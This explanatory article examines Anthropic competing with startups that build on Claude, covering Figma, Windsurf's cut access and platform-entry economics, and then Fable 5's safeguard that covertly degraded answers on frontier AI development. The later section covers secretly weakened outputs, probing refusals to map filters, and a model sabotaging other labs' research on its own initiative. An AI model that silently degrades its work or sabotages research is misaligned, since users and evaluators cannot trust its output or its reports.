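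Figma's growth sped up in the first quarter in which customers had Claude Design as an alternative. Retention fell by three points, but Figma's finance chief, Praveer Melwani, pointed out that the benefit of a March 2025 price change was starting to drop out of the comparison. He also reported that gross retention, the share of existing business Figma keeps before counting expansion, was stable in the mid-to-high 90s. About two-thirds of customers paying over $10,000 had added full seats, the most capable type of licence, since their previous renewal.

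Customers were plainly not leaving in large numbers, but these measures react slowly. A company that signed a one-year contract in February 2026 doesn't have to decide whether to renew until February 2027, whatever its designers think of Claude Design. Net dollar retention compares spending across twelve months, so most of the expansion behind the June figure could have happened before the launch. Figma had also begun enforcing limits on AI use on March 18 and selling extra credits to customers who exceeded them. This new income began within a month of Claude Design's launch and could have hidden a modest loss elsewhere.

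Figma's forecasts are a better measure, because its managers knew about the new rival when they made them. In May they expected second-quarter revenue of $348 million to $350 million, and the company took in $370.1 million, about 6% above the middle of that range. In August they expected $373 million to $375 million for the third quarter, and the result was nearly 5% higher. Melwani bases forecasts mainly on well-established trends, so beating them is partly routine. Still, a company usually misses its forecasts when it is losing business to a new competitor faster than it expected.

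The spread of coding agents such as Claude Code may even have helped Figma. Agents can read and edit Figma files through a server that Figma runs using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic developed for connecting AI to other software. Use of the server to bring work into Figma rose 75% between the first and second quarters. In the first quarter, customers paying over $100,000 a year who used the server added full seats about 70% faster than those who didn't, though companies that are expanding in Figma anyway are more likely to try everything it offers. Field acknowledged that people also pull designs out of Figma to build them elsewhere.

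Growth then slowed to 43% in the third quarter, and Figma forecast about 33% for the fourth. Part of the slowdown may be deliberate. In November the company gave customers more AI credits at the same price. It said the aim was to get more people using the tools, and Melwani said the change might reduce revenue in the near term. The extra credits could also be a response to competition, since Claude Design comes with a Claude subscription that many of the same customers already pay for.

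### Why the shares fell anyway

Figma's shares fell about 7% on the day Anthropic launched Claude Design. The record revenue that followed does not show that investors were wrong, because revenue is only what customers paid over the past three months. The share price depends on what investors think Figma will earn over its whole future, including futures that are unlikely but very bad.

Suppose investors had decided on April 17 that Claude Design had a one-in-ten chance of eventually destroying 70% of Figma's value. Figma's shares should then have fallen by 7%, a tenth of 70%. In nine cases out of ten, its sales would be unaffected. Two good quarters make the bad outcome somewhat less likely, but they were probable even if investors had judged the risk correctly, so they can't show that the worry was foolish.

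The fall on launch day is reasonable evidence that investors saw Claude Design as a threat, but the longer slide in Figma's shares is poor evidence of the product's effect. The shares had risen above $140 after the company went public in 2025, and by mid-February 2026 they had fallen to about $23, during a sell-off that Fortune put at more than $285 billion for that month alone. On November 5 they opened at $20.90, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Figma Drops 10% After Filing Q3 2026 Results With the SEC* (2026). EconoTimes, citing CNBC, put the year's fall through November 4 at about 41%, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies gained 12%. Most of that loss must therefore date from the first seven weeks of the year, when investors were worried about AI's general effect on software companies and Claude Design was not yet on sale.

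Figma's shares fell further when it reported results. In August they lost about 16% after hours, although revenue had grown 48% and Figma had raised its forecast for the year. The Next Web's *Figma grew 48% and raised its outlook* attributed the drop to the cost of AI. The shares fell again after the November results, and were falling towards their lowest price in a year when Jadeja (2026), in *FIG Stock Could Surprise Wall Street as Figma Pushes Deeper Into AI*, suggested that margins could determine whether the pessimists were right.

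### The AI bill and Figma's own model

Suppliers such as Anthropic affect Figma's costs even if Claude Design never takes a customer from it. In the second quarter, Figma's revenue grew 48%, but its gross profit, which is revenue less the direct cost of providing the service, grew only 40%. Those direct costs rose from about $26 million to about $56 million in a year, as calculated from Figma's adjusted figures. Not all of the increase came from AI, but Melwani named inference (running models to answer users' requests) as the largest single reason for the year's change in free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and investment. Figma was also covering the AI costs of products still in testing, which it did not yet charge for.

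In February, before the quarrel, Fortune reported that AI costs were reducing Figma's gross margin. Charging for credits then helped the margin recover from 82% in the first quarter to 85% in the second. Figma still pays for each request it sends to an outside model, and when that model is Claude, the money goes to Anthropic, which makes Claude Design.

Figma has responded by spreading its requests across several suppliers and training its own models. In May Melwani described an investment in models trained on Figma's collection of design work and meant to do design tasks better and more cheaply. By August they were handling a growing share of requests to the Figma agent, an assistant that works on the canvas, as Figma (2026) emphasized in its second-quarter press release. Field said the effort could include further training of open-source models, "especially U.S.-based" ones. EconoTimes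 reported in November that the in-house model's share of the work had doubled and that users were undoing AI-generated output less often. It didn't give the starting share, so the increase could have been, for example, from 5% to 10% or from 30% to 60%.

Figma's stated reasons for this were speed, quality and cost. All three would apply even if Anthropic had never entered the design business, though the quarrel must have strengthened the case. Few startups could do the same. Figma had $1.7 billion in cash and securities in the summer and more than a decade of experience with designers' work, so its good year is limited comfort to a young company whose product is mostly a well-made layer on top of Claude.

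By November the partnership seemed to have loosened but not ended. Melwani told CNBC that Figma was open to using its own model wherever it could produce comparable results faster or at lower cost, which leaves room for outside models on other work. It is unclear how much of that work still goes to Claude, and Figma can now move it easily because its systems choose a model for each task. Nobody else from Anthropic took Krieger's place on the board. The eight directors Figma nominated in June included investors and the heads of ServiceNow and Duolingo, but nobody from an AI lab.

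## Does Anthropic compete with the companies that build on Claude?

It does, and the company has said so openly. On October 26, 2026, the day Anthropic published its S-1, Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups* (2026) quoted it as saying it might do so "from time to time" in "select categories". (The application layer consists of products that run on somebody else's model.) "From time to time" understated its record. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026), The Information had by June counted 13 industry-specific tools that Anthropic had introduced since February 2025, which is about one every five weeks.

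So founders who generalised from Figma's experience were right that Anthropic would enter other customers' markets. But how much warning partners got, and what happened to them afterwards, varied considerably.

The Information reported that Anthropic used to tell customers when it was about to launch something that might compete with them, but no longer always did. Figma seems to have had some notice, since it dropped out of the Claude Design launch after learning that the tool would rival its own product, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (2026), which summarises the same report. If that is accurate, Figma had expected to take part in the launch without fully knowing what the product was, which makes Field's complaint about candour easier to understand.

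### Claude Code and the coding tools

Anthropic's first and most successful entry into its customers' markets was in programming. Tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot help programmers write code using models from several labs, including Anthropic. Anthropic released its own tool, Claude Code, in February 2025 and made it more widely available in the middle of the year. Its sales reached an annual rate of $1 billion within six months and passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Shopifreaks reported that by June it had overtaken Cursor and Copilot. PitchBook put its share of coding by businesses at 54%.

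These figures put Anthropic ahead of its customers, but the customers' sales may still have grown, since the whole market was growing fast. Anthropic also kept supplying them. It released Claude 4 in May 2025, three months after Claude Code first appeared. Cursor, Copilot and a coding agent called Devin all seemed to have direct access from the first day, though a similar tool called Windsurf did not, according to The American Bazaar.

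### The cut in Windsurf's access

OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. In early June 2025, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all the Claude 3 model capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, with "less than five days of notice" (DevX, *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*).

Windsurf quickly found other companies to run the older models. It still had no direct supply of Claude 4, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a news digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Users who wanted Claude 4 inside Windsurf had to open their own accounts with Anthropic and pay it directly. Users on the free plan had to do the same even for the older models.

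Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that computing capacity was short, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. A shortage explains why Anthropic had to ration Claude, but not why it cut Windsurf's access in particular, especially as Mohan said Windsurf had offered to pay for the full amount. Kaplan confirmed that the reported sale to OpenAI was the main reason.

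Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude over a planned purchase that OpenAI never completed. There is a fair case for refusing to supply a direct rival, but Windsurf was still independent as far as outsiders knew, as Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out. In July 2025 Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought Windsurf and announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again.

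OpenAI's involvement explains the case better than a wish to remove a competitor to Claude Code, because Cursor competed with Claude Code just as directly and kept its access. A founder whose tool loses access to its model may have nothing to sell until they find another model. Figma, by contrast, could keep selling its product after Claude Design came out.

### The add-ons of early 2026

On January 30, 2026, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Each gave Claude instructions and connections for a particular job. The legal plug-in reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements. Others covered sales, marketing and data analysis.

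The following Tuesday, shares in software and information companies fell sharply. In *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, Goodman reports drops of about 15% for Thomson Reuters, 14% for RELX, which owns LexisNexis, and nearly 20% for LegalZoom, which sells legal services online. Reuters reported in *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) that the day's losses deepened an existing selloff, which some investors blamed mainly on Anthropic.

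Investors were reacting to a forecast, as they later did with Figma. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was among those who called the fall an overreaction, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in *How Anthropic Tanked Equity Markets And Surpassed AI Competitors* (Low, 2026). Thomson Reuters shows why the damage might be limited. The plug-ins threatened the company's software for automating legal work more than its large legal database, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. An instruction file can tell Claude how to review a contract, but it doesn't contain decades of case law.

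On February 24 Anthropic announced partnerships that connected Claude to the legal resources of LegalZoom, Intapp and Harvey, a startup that makes AI tools for lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026) described the deals as a signal that Anthropic meant to work alongside existing software. The deals did little to help LegalZoom's share price. In *The Claude Crash and Its Lasting Impact*, Killacky (2026) tracked the shares of four legal companies until May 6 and found that only LegalZoom's kept falling after the first shock, losing about a third of their value in total. Killacky attributes this to LegalZoom selling the routine legal work that a plug-in can do most easily. One analyst's price chart isn't proof of that, but the explanation fits the Thomson Reuters case.

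### Launches from May to October

In May Anthropic released Claude for Legal and Claude for Small Business. It also greatly expanded its product for financial firms, adding ready-made agents for jobs such as building pitch books and closing the monthly accounts. Shopifreaks described the legal and finance features as aimed at startups such as Harvey and Rogo. Anthropic had announced a partnership with Harvey less than three months earlier.

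Anthropic's autumn launches reached a wider public. On October 8 it released test versions of Claude Dashboards, for live charts of a company's data, and Claude Motion, for animated explainers. In the same announcement, *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026), it made its document, slide and design tools available on every plan, including the free one. On October 21 it introduced Claude Duet, an agent that acts on its own initiative, at first only for some American subscribers who joined a waiting list (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026).

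It is too early to measure how these affected anyone's sales, and a small company that makes presentation software would not have to report lost sales anyway. Meanwhile, Anthropic was courting the same kind of company. In early October it offered startups a free year of its Team plan and $1,000 in credits (Hale 2026, *Anthropic is offering startups a free year of Claude Team*).

### Why a supplier enters, and what holds it back

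If customers pay $100 for a startup's product and $40 of that goes to Anthropic for tokens, Anthropic has an obvious incentive to compete for the other $60. It also has a defensive motive, because a startup that owns the customer relationship can replace Claude with a cheaper model, and the customer may never notice. PitchBook adds that Anthropic's strength in coding is a concentration risk, which gives the company a reason to seek sales in law, finance and other fields.

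A company that supplies a market can also learn which parts of it are worth entering, while startups pay to try hundreds of ideas, most of which fail. Anthropic doesn't need to read customers' requests to see which ideas worked. It counts each customer's tokens for billing, and a startup whose bill triples in six months has found something people want. The requests themselves would show far more, including which tasks Claude fails at, which is why there is fear about stored data. Anthropic was well placed to learn from its bills because its models took nearly 80% of API spending in January 2026 among the companies whose expenses the startup Ramp tracks, according to the article that Low reposted.

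The main restraint on Anthropic competing with its partners is that they can leave. Suppose, with invented figures, that entering one market would add $30 million a year to Anthropic's profit, and that it earns $1 billion a year from partners in all its other markets. If the entry drives away more than 3% of that business, Anthropic would have done better to stay out.

Intel generally avoided competing with companies that made devices to work with its processors, and entered their markets mainly where it thought their products were poor, according to earlier research summarised in *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018). Those companies had to spend heavily on products that worked only with Intel's technology, and they would not have done so if they had expected Intel to copy the successful ones.

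Anthropic has less reason to show this restraint. Startups that can swap one model for another invest less in Claude specifically, so Anthropic has less investment to protect. A good reputation is also worth protecting only while people believe in it, and after 13 launches, many of the partners who would leave over a fourteenth have probably already arranged to leave.

### A startup against its supplier

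An invented example shows the costs that decide such a contest. A startup sells a contract-review tool to law firms for $100 per lawyer per month. It pays Anthropic $40 for Claude and spends $40 on support, sales and programmers who adapt the tool to the way lawyers work. These costs total $80, so the startup keeps $20 and can't charge less than $80 for long. Running the model costs Anthropic $15, so it makes $25 a month on each lawyer the startup signs up.

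Now Anthropic offers law firms a similar tool. Computing costs it $15 per lawyer, while the startup pays $40 for Claude. This difference gives Anthropic no advantage, because it loses the $25 profit it was already making on each lawyer who switches from the startup. Its direct price therefore has to cover $40 in computing and lost profit, the same amount the startup pays for Claude, plus whatever it spends on selling and supporting the tool. The advantage goes to whichever company does the rest of the work for less.

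Anthropic might do the rest for $25 if the law firm already uses Claude and the new tool takes little effort to sell. It could then undercut the startup by charging $65. But it might have to spend $50 because it needs to hire people who understand law firms. Any price below $90 would then leave Anthropic worse off than before, so it wouldn't gain by undercutting the startup's $80 price.

The calculation changes if the startup has already moved to another model, because Anthropic then has no wholesale profit to lose.

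| Lowest price at which Anthropic gains by selling direct | Its other costs are $25 | Its other costs are $50 |
|---|---|---|
| The startup uses Claude | $65 | $90 |
| The startup uses another model | $40 | $65 |

Switching to a model that costs $10 instead of $40 would let the startup lower its price to $50, which undercuts Anthropic in the second column but not in the first. However, switching would also remove one of Anthropic's reasons to stay out of the startup's market.

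The example assumes that the two tools are equally good. If lawyers think the startup's tool is worth $20 more, they will pay $80 for it even when Anthropic charges $65. Several of the companies in The Information's report made a similar case to customers, saying that their products suited the industry better, met its requirements for observability (being able to see what an AI system did) or offered a choice of models, which Anthropic is unlikely to match.

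Real startups have two further problems. First, Anthropic sets the price they pay for Claude, which is $40 in this example. Shopifreaks reported that Anthropic's move to usage-based pricing had already raised customers' bills and led companies such as Uber to cap their employees' use. Second, Anthropic may accept a smaller profit for a while to win the market. If its other costs were $40 per lawyer, the same as the startup's, and it charged $70, it would make $15 per lawyer instead of $25, while the startup would lose $10 per lawyer if it matched the price. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze when a dominant supplier does it. It may not look like a price cut, because a tool included in an existing Claude subscription costs the customer nothing extra.

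### What happened on Amazon and in the app stores

Economists have measured what happens when the owner of a marketplace starts competing with the businesses that depend on it. In the best-known study, Zhu and Liu looked at Amazon, which sells goods itself and also lets others sell on its site. In June 2013 they collected data on 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered, and ten months later they checked which of these Amazon had started to sell.

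Amazon had entered 3% of them. It was more likely to enter when a product sold well, had a high price and got good reviews, and less likely when sellers had to answer many customer questions about it. To estimate the effects, Zhu and Liu matched each product Amazon had entered with a similar one it had not. The entered products sold better and cost less to ship, so shoppers benefited. The original seller was 6 percentage points more likely to have stopped offering the product. Sellers whose products Amazon had entered also cut their total range on the site by 24% compared with other sellers, although Amazon had typically entered only one or two of their products.

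That last result is the closest parallel to what founders told the Journal, since a single entry by Amazon made sellers wary of the whole platform. The matching could still have missed a hidden factor, such as Amazon picking products that outside sellers were about to drop anyway. Zhu and Liu calculated that such a factor would have to shift the odds of entry by at least 30% to explain away their main product results. They also couldn't observe whether Amazon had used sellers' data to choose the products.

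Partners may react before a platform owner competes with them. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied Android developers after Apple had released its own app of a certain kind for the iPhone but before Google had followed on Android. Google usually did follow, so Apple's launch served as a warning. Developers of the threatened apps cut their updates by about 5% and raised prices by about 2%, apparently to earn what they could before Google entered. They put more effort into their other apps and into new ones. Developers with popular apps instead improved the threatened app, either to defend its position or to make it worth buying. The evidence covers only three kinds of app (flashlights, podcasts and a feature that locks a device to one app). Wen and Zhu thought the overall effect on welfare was ambiguous, because some of the abandoned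 work would have duplicated existing apps.

A platform owner's entry into a market can even help its partners. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer et al., 2016) examined about 7,000 Android apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015 and found that developers of competing photography apps innovated more afterwards, probably because Google had drawn attention to the whole category.

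*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) suggests a way to reconcile these results. It compares iPhone apps with similar Android apps around 23 occasions when Apple entered a market in its own App Store. On average, 23% fewer new competitors appeared afterwards, but many markets showed no measurable change, and most of the harm fell on the apps most similar to Apple's. The effect also depended on how Apple entered. Rival apps raised their prices by an average of 65 cents when Apple built a feature into the iPhone's operating system, but by only 4 cents when it released a separate app that users had to choose. By analogy, the startups that compete with Claude's slide and design tools may face more harm from the October change that gave those tools to every Claude user than from the original launches.

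The analogy is limited because Amazon and Apple control access to customers, and Anthropic mostly doesn't. A law firm can buy a startup's tool without visiting an Anthropic website, and the startup can switch models quickly, whereas an iPhone developer can't move its customers to another phone. However, Apple doesn't charge developers each time someone uses an app, while Anthropic charges startups for using its models, and those charges can make up a large part of their costs.

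### What partners get in return

Startups that build on Claude also benefit when Anthropic improves it. A better model improves the contract-review tool without any work by the startup, and products like Claude Code bring in a large part of the money that pays for that model. But every competitor gets the same improvement at once, including Anthropic's own tool, so the startup may lose its advantage even as its product gets better.

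Some partners also gain a sales channel through Anthropic's marketplace, which lists products such as Netlify Enterprise, a service for publishing the apps that people build with Claude. Anthropic's finance agents use data from suppliers such as FactSet and Moody's, and that data becomes more useful when Claude can work with it.

How much a company should welcome people using its software through Claude depends on what it owns. According to The Information's *Why Salesforce and Figma Are Placing Opposing Bets*, Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records, seems unafraid of a future in which people reach its software through Claude without ever opening it, while Figma wants a different future. Salesforce would still hold the records, but Figma's product is the place where people do the work, as are the products of most startups that build on Claude.

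Contracts can address part of the fear about data. A customer with enough bargaining power can make its supplier promise not to train models on its requests and, separately, not to use them to plan products. A small startup will usually have to accept the standard terms. Under any contract, Anthropic will still know how many tokens it sells to each customer.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google compete with their customers too. OpenAI sells Codex, and it tried to buy Windsurf while supplying models to other coding companies. In early 2026 it released products that could do much the same as Anthropic's most advanced tools, according to the article Low reposted. Google had been competing with Android app developers for years before companies started building on language models, and Stitch is a more recent case.

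Anthropic's market position was more unusual than its conduct. By one measure it had most of the API market, so its product launches threatened more of its own customers than a rival's launches would have threatened of the rival's. Its decision to cut Windsurf's access to Claude is harder to explain by market position, because Anthropic chose to do it and gave Windsurf less than a week to adjust.

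## Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research questions

Startups that build on Claude were worried about Anthropic's own products. In June 2026, people who build AI models complained about something else, a safeguard that secretly weakened the answers of Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard on June 9, the day it released the model. It apologised the next day for hiding the safeguard and announced a visible replacement that week.

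### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic at first judged models of this class too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding weaknesses in software. In April it gave the first one, Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems. In June it gave the same group Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and released Fable 5 to everyone else. Both models cost $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

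Fable 5's safeguards depend on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. In the post, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When one of them flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company had made the classifiers cautious and expected them to flag some harmless requests.

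### What the hidden limit did

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the post did not mention a further safeguard. Anthropic described it only in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card. It applied to requests about "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable large language models, the type of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, which prepare and feed in the text for the first and largest stage of training; the infrastructure that spreads training across many machines; and the design of AI chips.

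Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, quoted the original. According to the original, Fable 5 would still answer requests of this kind, but Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness in one of several ways. Anthropic could alter the text the model received. It could also apply steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of its parameters.

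Some summaries, including the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, described the hidden limit as a redirect to a weaker model. Anthropic had ruled that out in the original passage. The difference matters to users because a redirect to Opus 4.8 would at least have given them that model's best answer.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Most customers would never have encountered it, but it could have affected a few of them often. If 0.1% of organisations sent all the affected requests and accounted for 1% of Claude's traffic, the limit applied to 3% of their requests. If they accounted for only 0.1% of traffic, it applied to 30%. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people on social media were sure the overall rate was higher than Anthropic said. Because the limit was hidden,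 they had no good way to check.

### The apology and the new policy

The criticism began within hours and came from some of Anthropic's usual allies as well as its opponents. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic told Fortune it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limit visible.

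Anthropic's account for developers gave a fuller explanation, which Willison reproduced. Anthropic said users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be targeted more narrowly and released sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests caught by mistake). Anthropic had chosen secrecy for that reason, but now said users should be able to see which safeguards were in place and why.

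Under the new policy, anyone on Claude's website or apps whose question triggers the limit gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice of the switch. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, according to the June 11 revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Developers can instead have another model answer automatically, and the response then records the switch. A company running thousands of requests can therefore count how many the limit affected.

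The restriction itself remained. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so some researchers with harmless questions probably lost access to Fable 5's answers as a result of the correction. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Mowshowitz gave the reversal an A+ but the explanation a B-, because he wanted the company to take more responsibility for how the mistake had happened.

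### Anthropic's reasons

In the system card, Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development, especially at companies whose safeguards might be weaker than its own, though it was uncertain how severe the risk was. A model that helps write training software can let developers finish the next model sooner, and that model may then help with the one after it. This leaves developers less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour between generations.

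Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that Anthropic also said it didn't want "foreign adversaries" to use Claude to erode America's advantage. Neither version of the system card's passage on the limit includes that reason. It would explain why Anthropic wanted more than its terms of service, which already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. A foreign group using disguised accounts would ignore those terms.

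These two reasons point to different policies. If foreign adversaries are the problem, Anthropic could check who its customers are and let trusted ones through. It announced such a programme for biologists on launch day and planned another for cybersecurity organisations, but announced nothing similar for AI developers. Vetting helps much less if the problem is the overall pace of AI, because a well-meaning American lab also speeds up progress. The lack of a programme for AI developers therefore fits the worry about pace better than the worry about adversaries, though it also fits a wish to hold back competitors.

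Anthropic's own tests make the worry about pace look less urgent. The company concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff, and it did not see AI causing a sustained doubling in the speed of its progress. Mowshowitz noted a tension between this conclusion and a safeguard against accelerating other labs. The two are compatible, because a model can save engineers a lot of time on well-defined tasks without replacing anyone. Still, Anthropic based the limit on a danger it expected to grow, while customers faced the drawbacks immediately.

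Transformer mentioned another possible motive, which Anthropic had not stated. A company with a large lead might be able to pause and spend the time on safety. This explanation would be more persuasive if Anthropic had not dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down.

### Did it hold back competitors?

Anthropic meant to hinder some people building rival models. It justified the limit partly as a way to enforce its ban on using Claude to build such models, and the revised system card still has a heading that refers to "competitive use safeguards". The objection is that the limit was anticompetitive because it harmed rivals more than refusing to help them would have.

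Nathan Lambert, who works on open-weight models, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to filter questions about cybersecurity and biology. He thought the company was being consistent when it did so openly, but wrote that it had combined these reasonable policies with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". He asked why it hadn't used a classifier to send AI research requests to a weaker model, as it did for the other two subjects.

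The limit probably hurt smaller developers most. OpenAI and Google can use their own frontier models to help build the next ones, but a university group or a startup training an open-weight model has to pay for access to another company's model. Yet a small group with few chips can do less than Google to speed up the frontier, so the developers hurt most were less relevant to Anthropic's stated concern about pace.

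A researcher denied Fable 5 might lose a great deal on one task and almost nothing on another. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming test, Fable 5 scored 29.3%, against 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The scores were much closer on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. In Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, against 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 83.4% for GPT-5.5. Neither test specifically measures skill at building training systems.

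Keeping the limits secret did additional harm because a developer who gets a deliberately weak answer may spend days trying to make it work after paying full price for it, whereas a refusal would let them switch to another model at once. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers complained about wasted tokens and money. Economists call imposing such expenses on competitors "raising rivals' costs," and on this point the charge of anticompetitive conduct was sound, whatever Anthropic intended.

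The charge has been weaker since the change, because Anthropic now openly refuses competitors part of a service, much as it refused to supply Windsurf when OpenAI was about to buy it. Mowshowitz thinks a company may reasonably stop customers from using its product to build a competing one, even if the motive is partly commercial. The LessWrong copy of his review also includes a suggestion that Anthropic may have trained Fable 5 on internal documents, in which case detailed answers about building models could reveal trade secrets. That would be an ordinary business reason for the limit, but it is speculation.

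Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. He called this the opposite of the safe path. Disclosing the limit would not resolve this objection. Progress should still be slower if only one lab has this help than if every lab does, so the limit makes some sense as a way to slow progress. The disagreement is about whether slower progress is worth leaving one company further ahead.

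Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about the effect on research outside the AI industry. Someone using AI to study cancer could trigger the biology classifiers with one question and the AI development limit with another. Anthropic said the limit should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but a medical researcher could not confirm that while the limit was hidden.

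### A benchmark with secretly degraded answers

The second objection was that the hidden limit made benchmark scores unreliable. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to compare models. If a model's maker secretly degrades some of the answers, an evaluator can't tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or a safeguard.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 questions about training AI models, the model would get 80% right without any limit. If the limit affects 50 of the questions and cuts the success rate on those to 40%, the model gets 20 of them right, plus 120 of the other 150. The evaluator then reports a score of 140 out of 200, or 70%, and wrongly ranks the model below a rival that scores 75%.

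If *a* is the model's real success rate, *f* is the fraction of answers degraded and *d* is the success rate on those answers, the reported score is (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *d*. The evaluator sees only this score, and many combinations of *a*, *f* and *d* produce the same one.

| Real success rate | Share of answers degraded | Success rate on degraded answers | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | – | 70% |
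| 80% | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| 90% | 40% | 40% | 70% |

On a 200-question test, luck typically moves the score by about 3 percentage points. Adding questions would reduce that error, but not the 10 points lost to the limit in the example.

If the limit is visible, the evaluator knows which 50 answers it affected. They can report that the model got 80% of the other 150 right and that the limit affected a quarter of the test. Without the limit, the model might not have scored 80% on those 50 questions, since they may be harder than the rest.

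The limit probably did very little damage to most published benchmarks. If it affected 0.03% of the questions in a general test, it could lower the score by at most 0.03 percentage points. The objection is strong only for tests of AI development. People need those tests to judge whether models are about to speed up AI research, which is the danger Anthropic gave as its reason for the limit. Anthropic could measure that ability in Mythos 5, which didn't have the added safeguards, but an academic with an ordinary Fable 5 account could not.

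Visible limits also make scores harder to interpret, but the problem is easier to handle. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench test, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, but 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered one of its safeguards and passed to Opus 4.8. If the uninterrupted attempts succeeded as often as Mythos 5 did, the interrupted ones must have succeeded about 70% of the time, well below the 82.7% that Opus 4.8 scored on the whole test. The interrupted tasks may have been harder, or changing models partway through may have lowered the success rate. This estimate is rough, and it requires knowing how many attempts were interrupted.

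Independent testers ranked Fable 5 at or near the top when they counted Opus 4.8's replacement answers, but its rank dropped significantly when they counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A customer choosing a product may want the combined score, while a scientist studying Fable 5 wants to leave Opus 4.8 out, but neither can make that choice when the limit is hidden.

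### What a visible refusal reveals

Anthropic had a serious argument for secrecy. A sender who sees a refusal learns that the request was forbidden, and an attacker who sees enough refusals can work out roughly where Anthropic draws the line. Anthropic then has to compensate by blocking a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. If attackers can't tell when the limit applies, the company can draw the line closer to what it wants to stop.

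Honest users can't tell when Fable 5 is limiting its answers either, so anyone who knows that it may be doing so has reason to suspect every poor answer about machine learning, including the many that are ordinary mistakes. Mowshowitz argued that openly blocking ten times as many requests would be less disruptive than leaving a much larger group of users wondering whether Anthropic had sabotaged their work. With open blocking, the worst outcome is an answer from Opus 4.8, which he considers a good model.

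Secrecy may also be least effective against the adversaries Anthropic most wanted to stop. Anthropic had disclosed that the limit existed, so a well-funded lab knew to look for it. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* predicted that China would need only a few hours to recognise the degraded answers and would then treat them as refusals. The estimate is a guess, but a large lab has engineers who can check the answers, so it is less likely than a student to believe a bad one.

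Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic assessed the risk that its model might undermine research at other AI developers on its own initiative. That would be a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their makers and users intend. The hidden limit, which Anthropic designed, had a milder version of the same effect. Lambert wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is "categorically misaligned AI". When Anthropic changed the policy, it also removed a footnote on how the original limit affected the model's alignment from that part of the card.

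In partial defence, Mowshowitz argued that every AI company trains its models to avoid or tone down some answers, and that users seldom know exactly how. But that training applies to everyone who uses the model, while the Fable 5 limit took effect only when a user seemed to be doing a particular kind of work.

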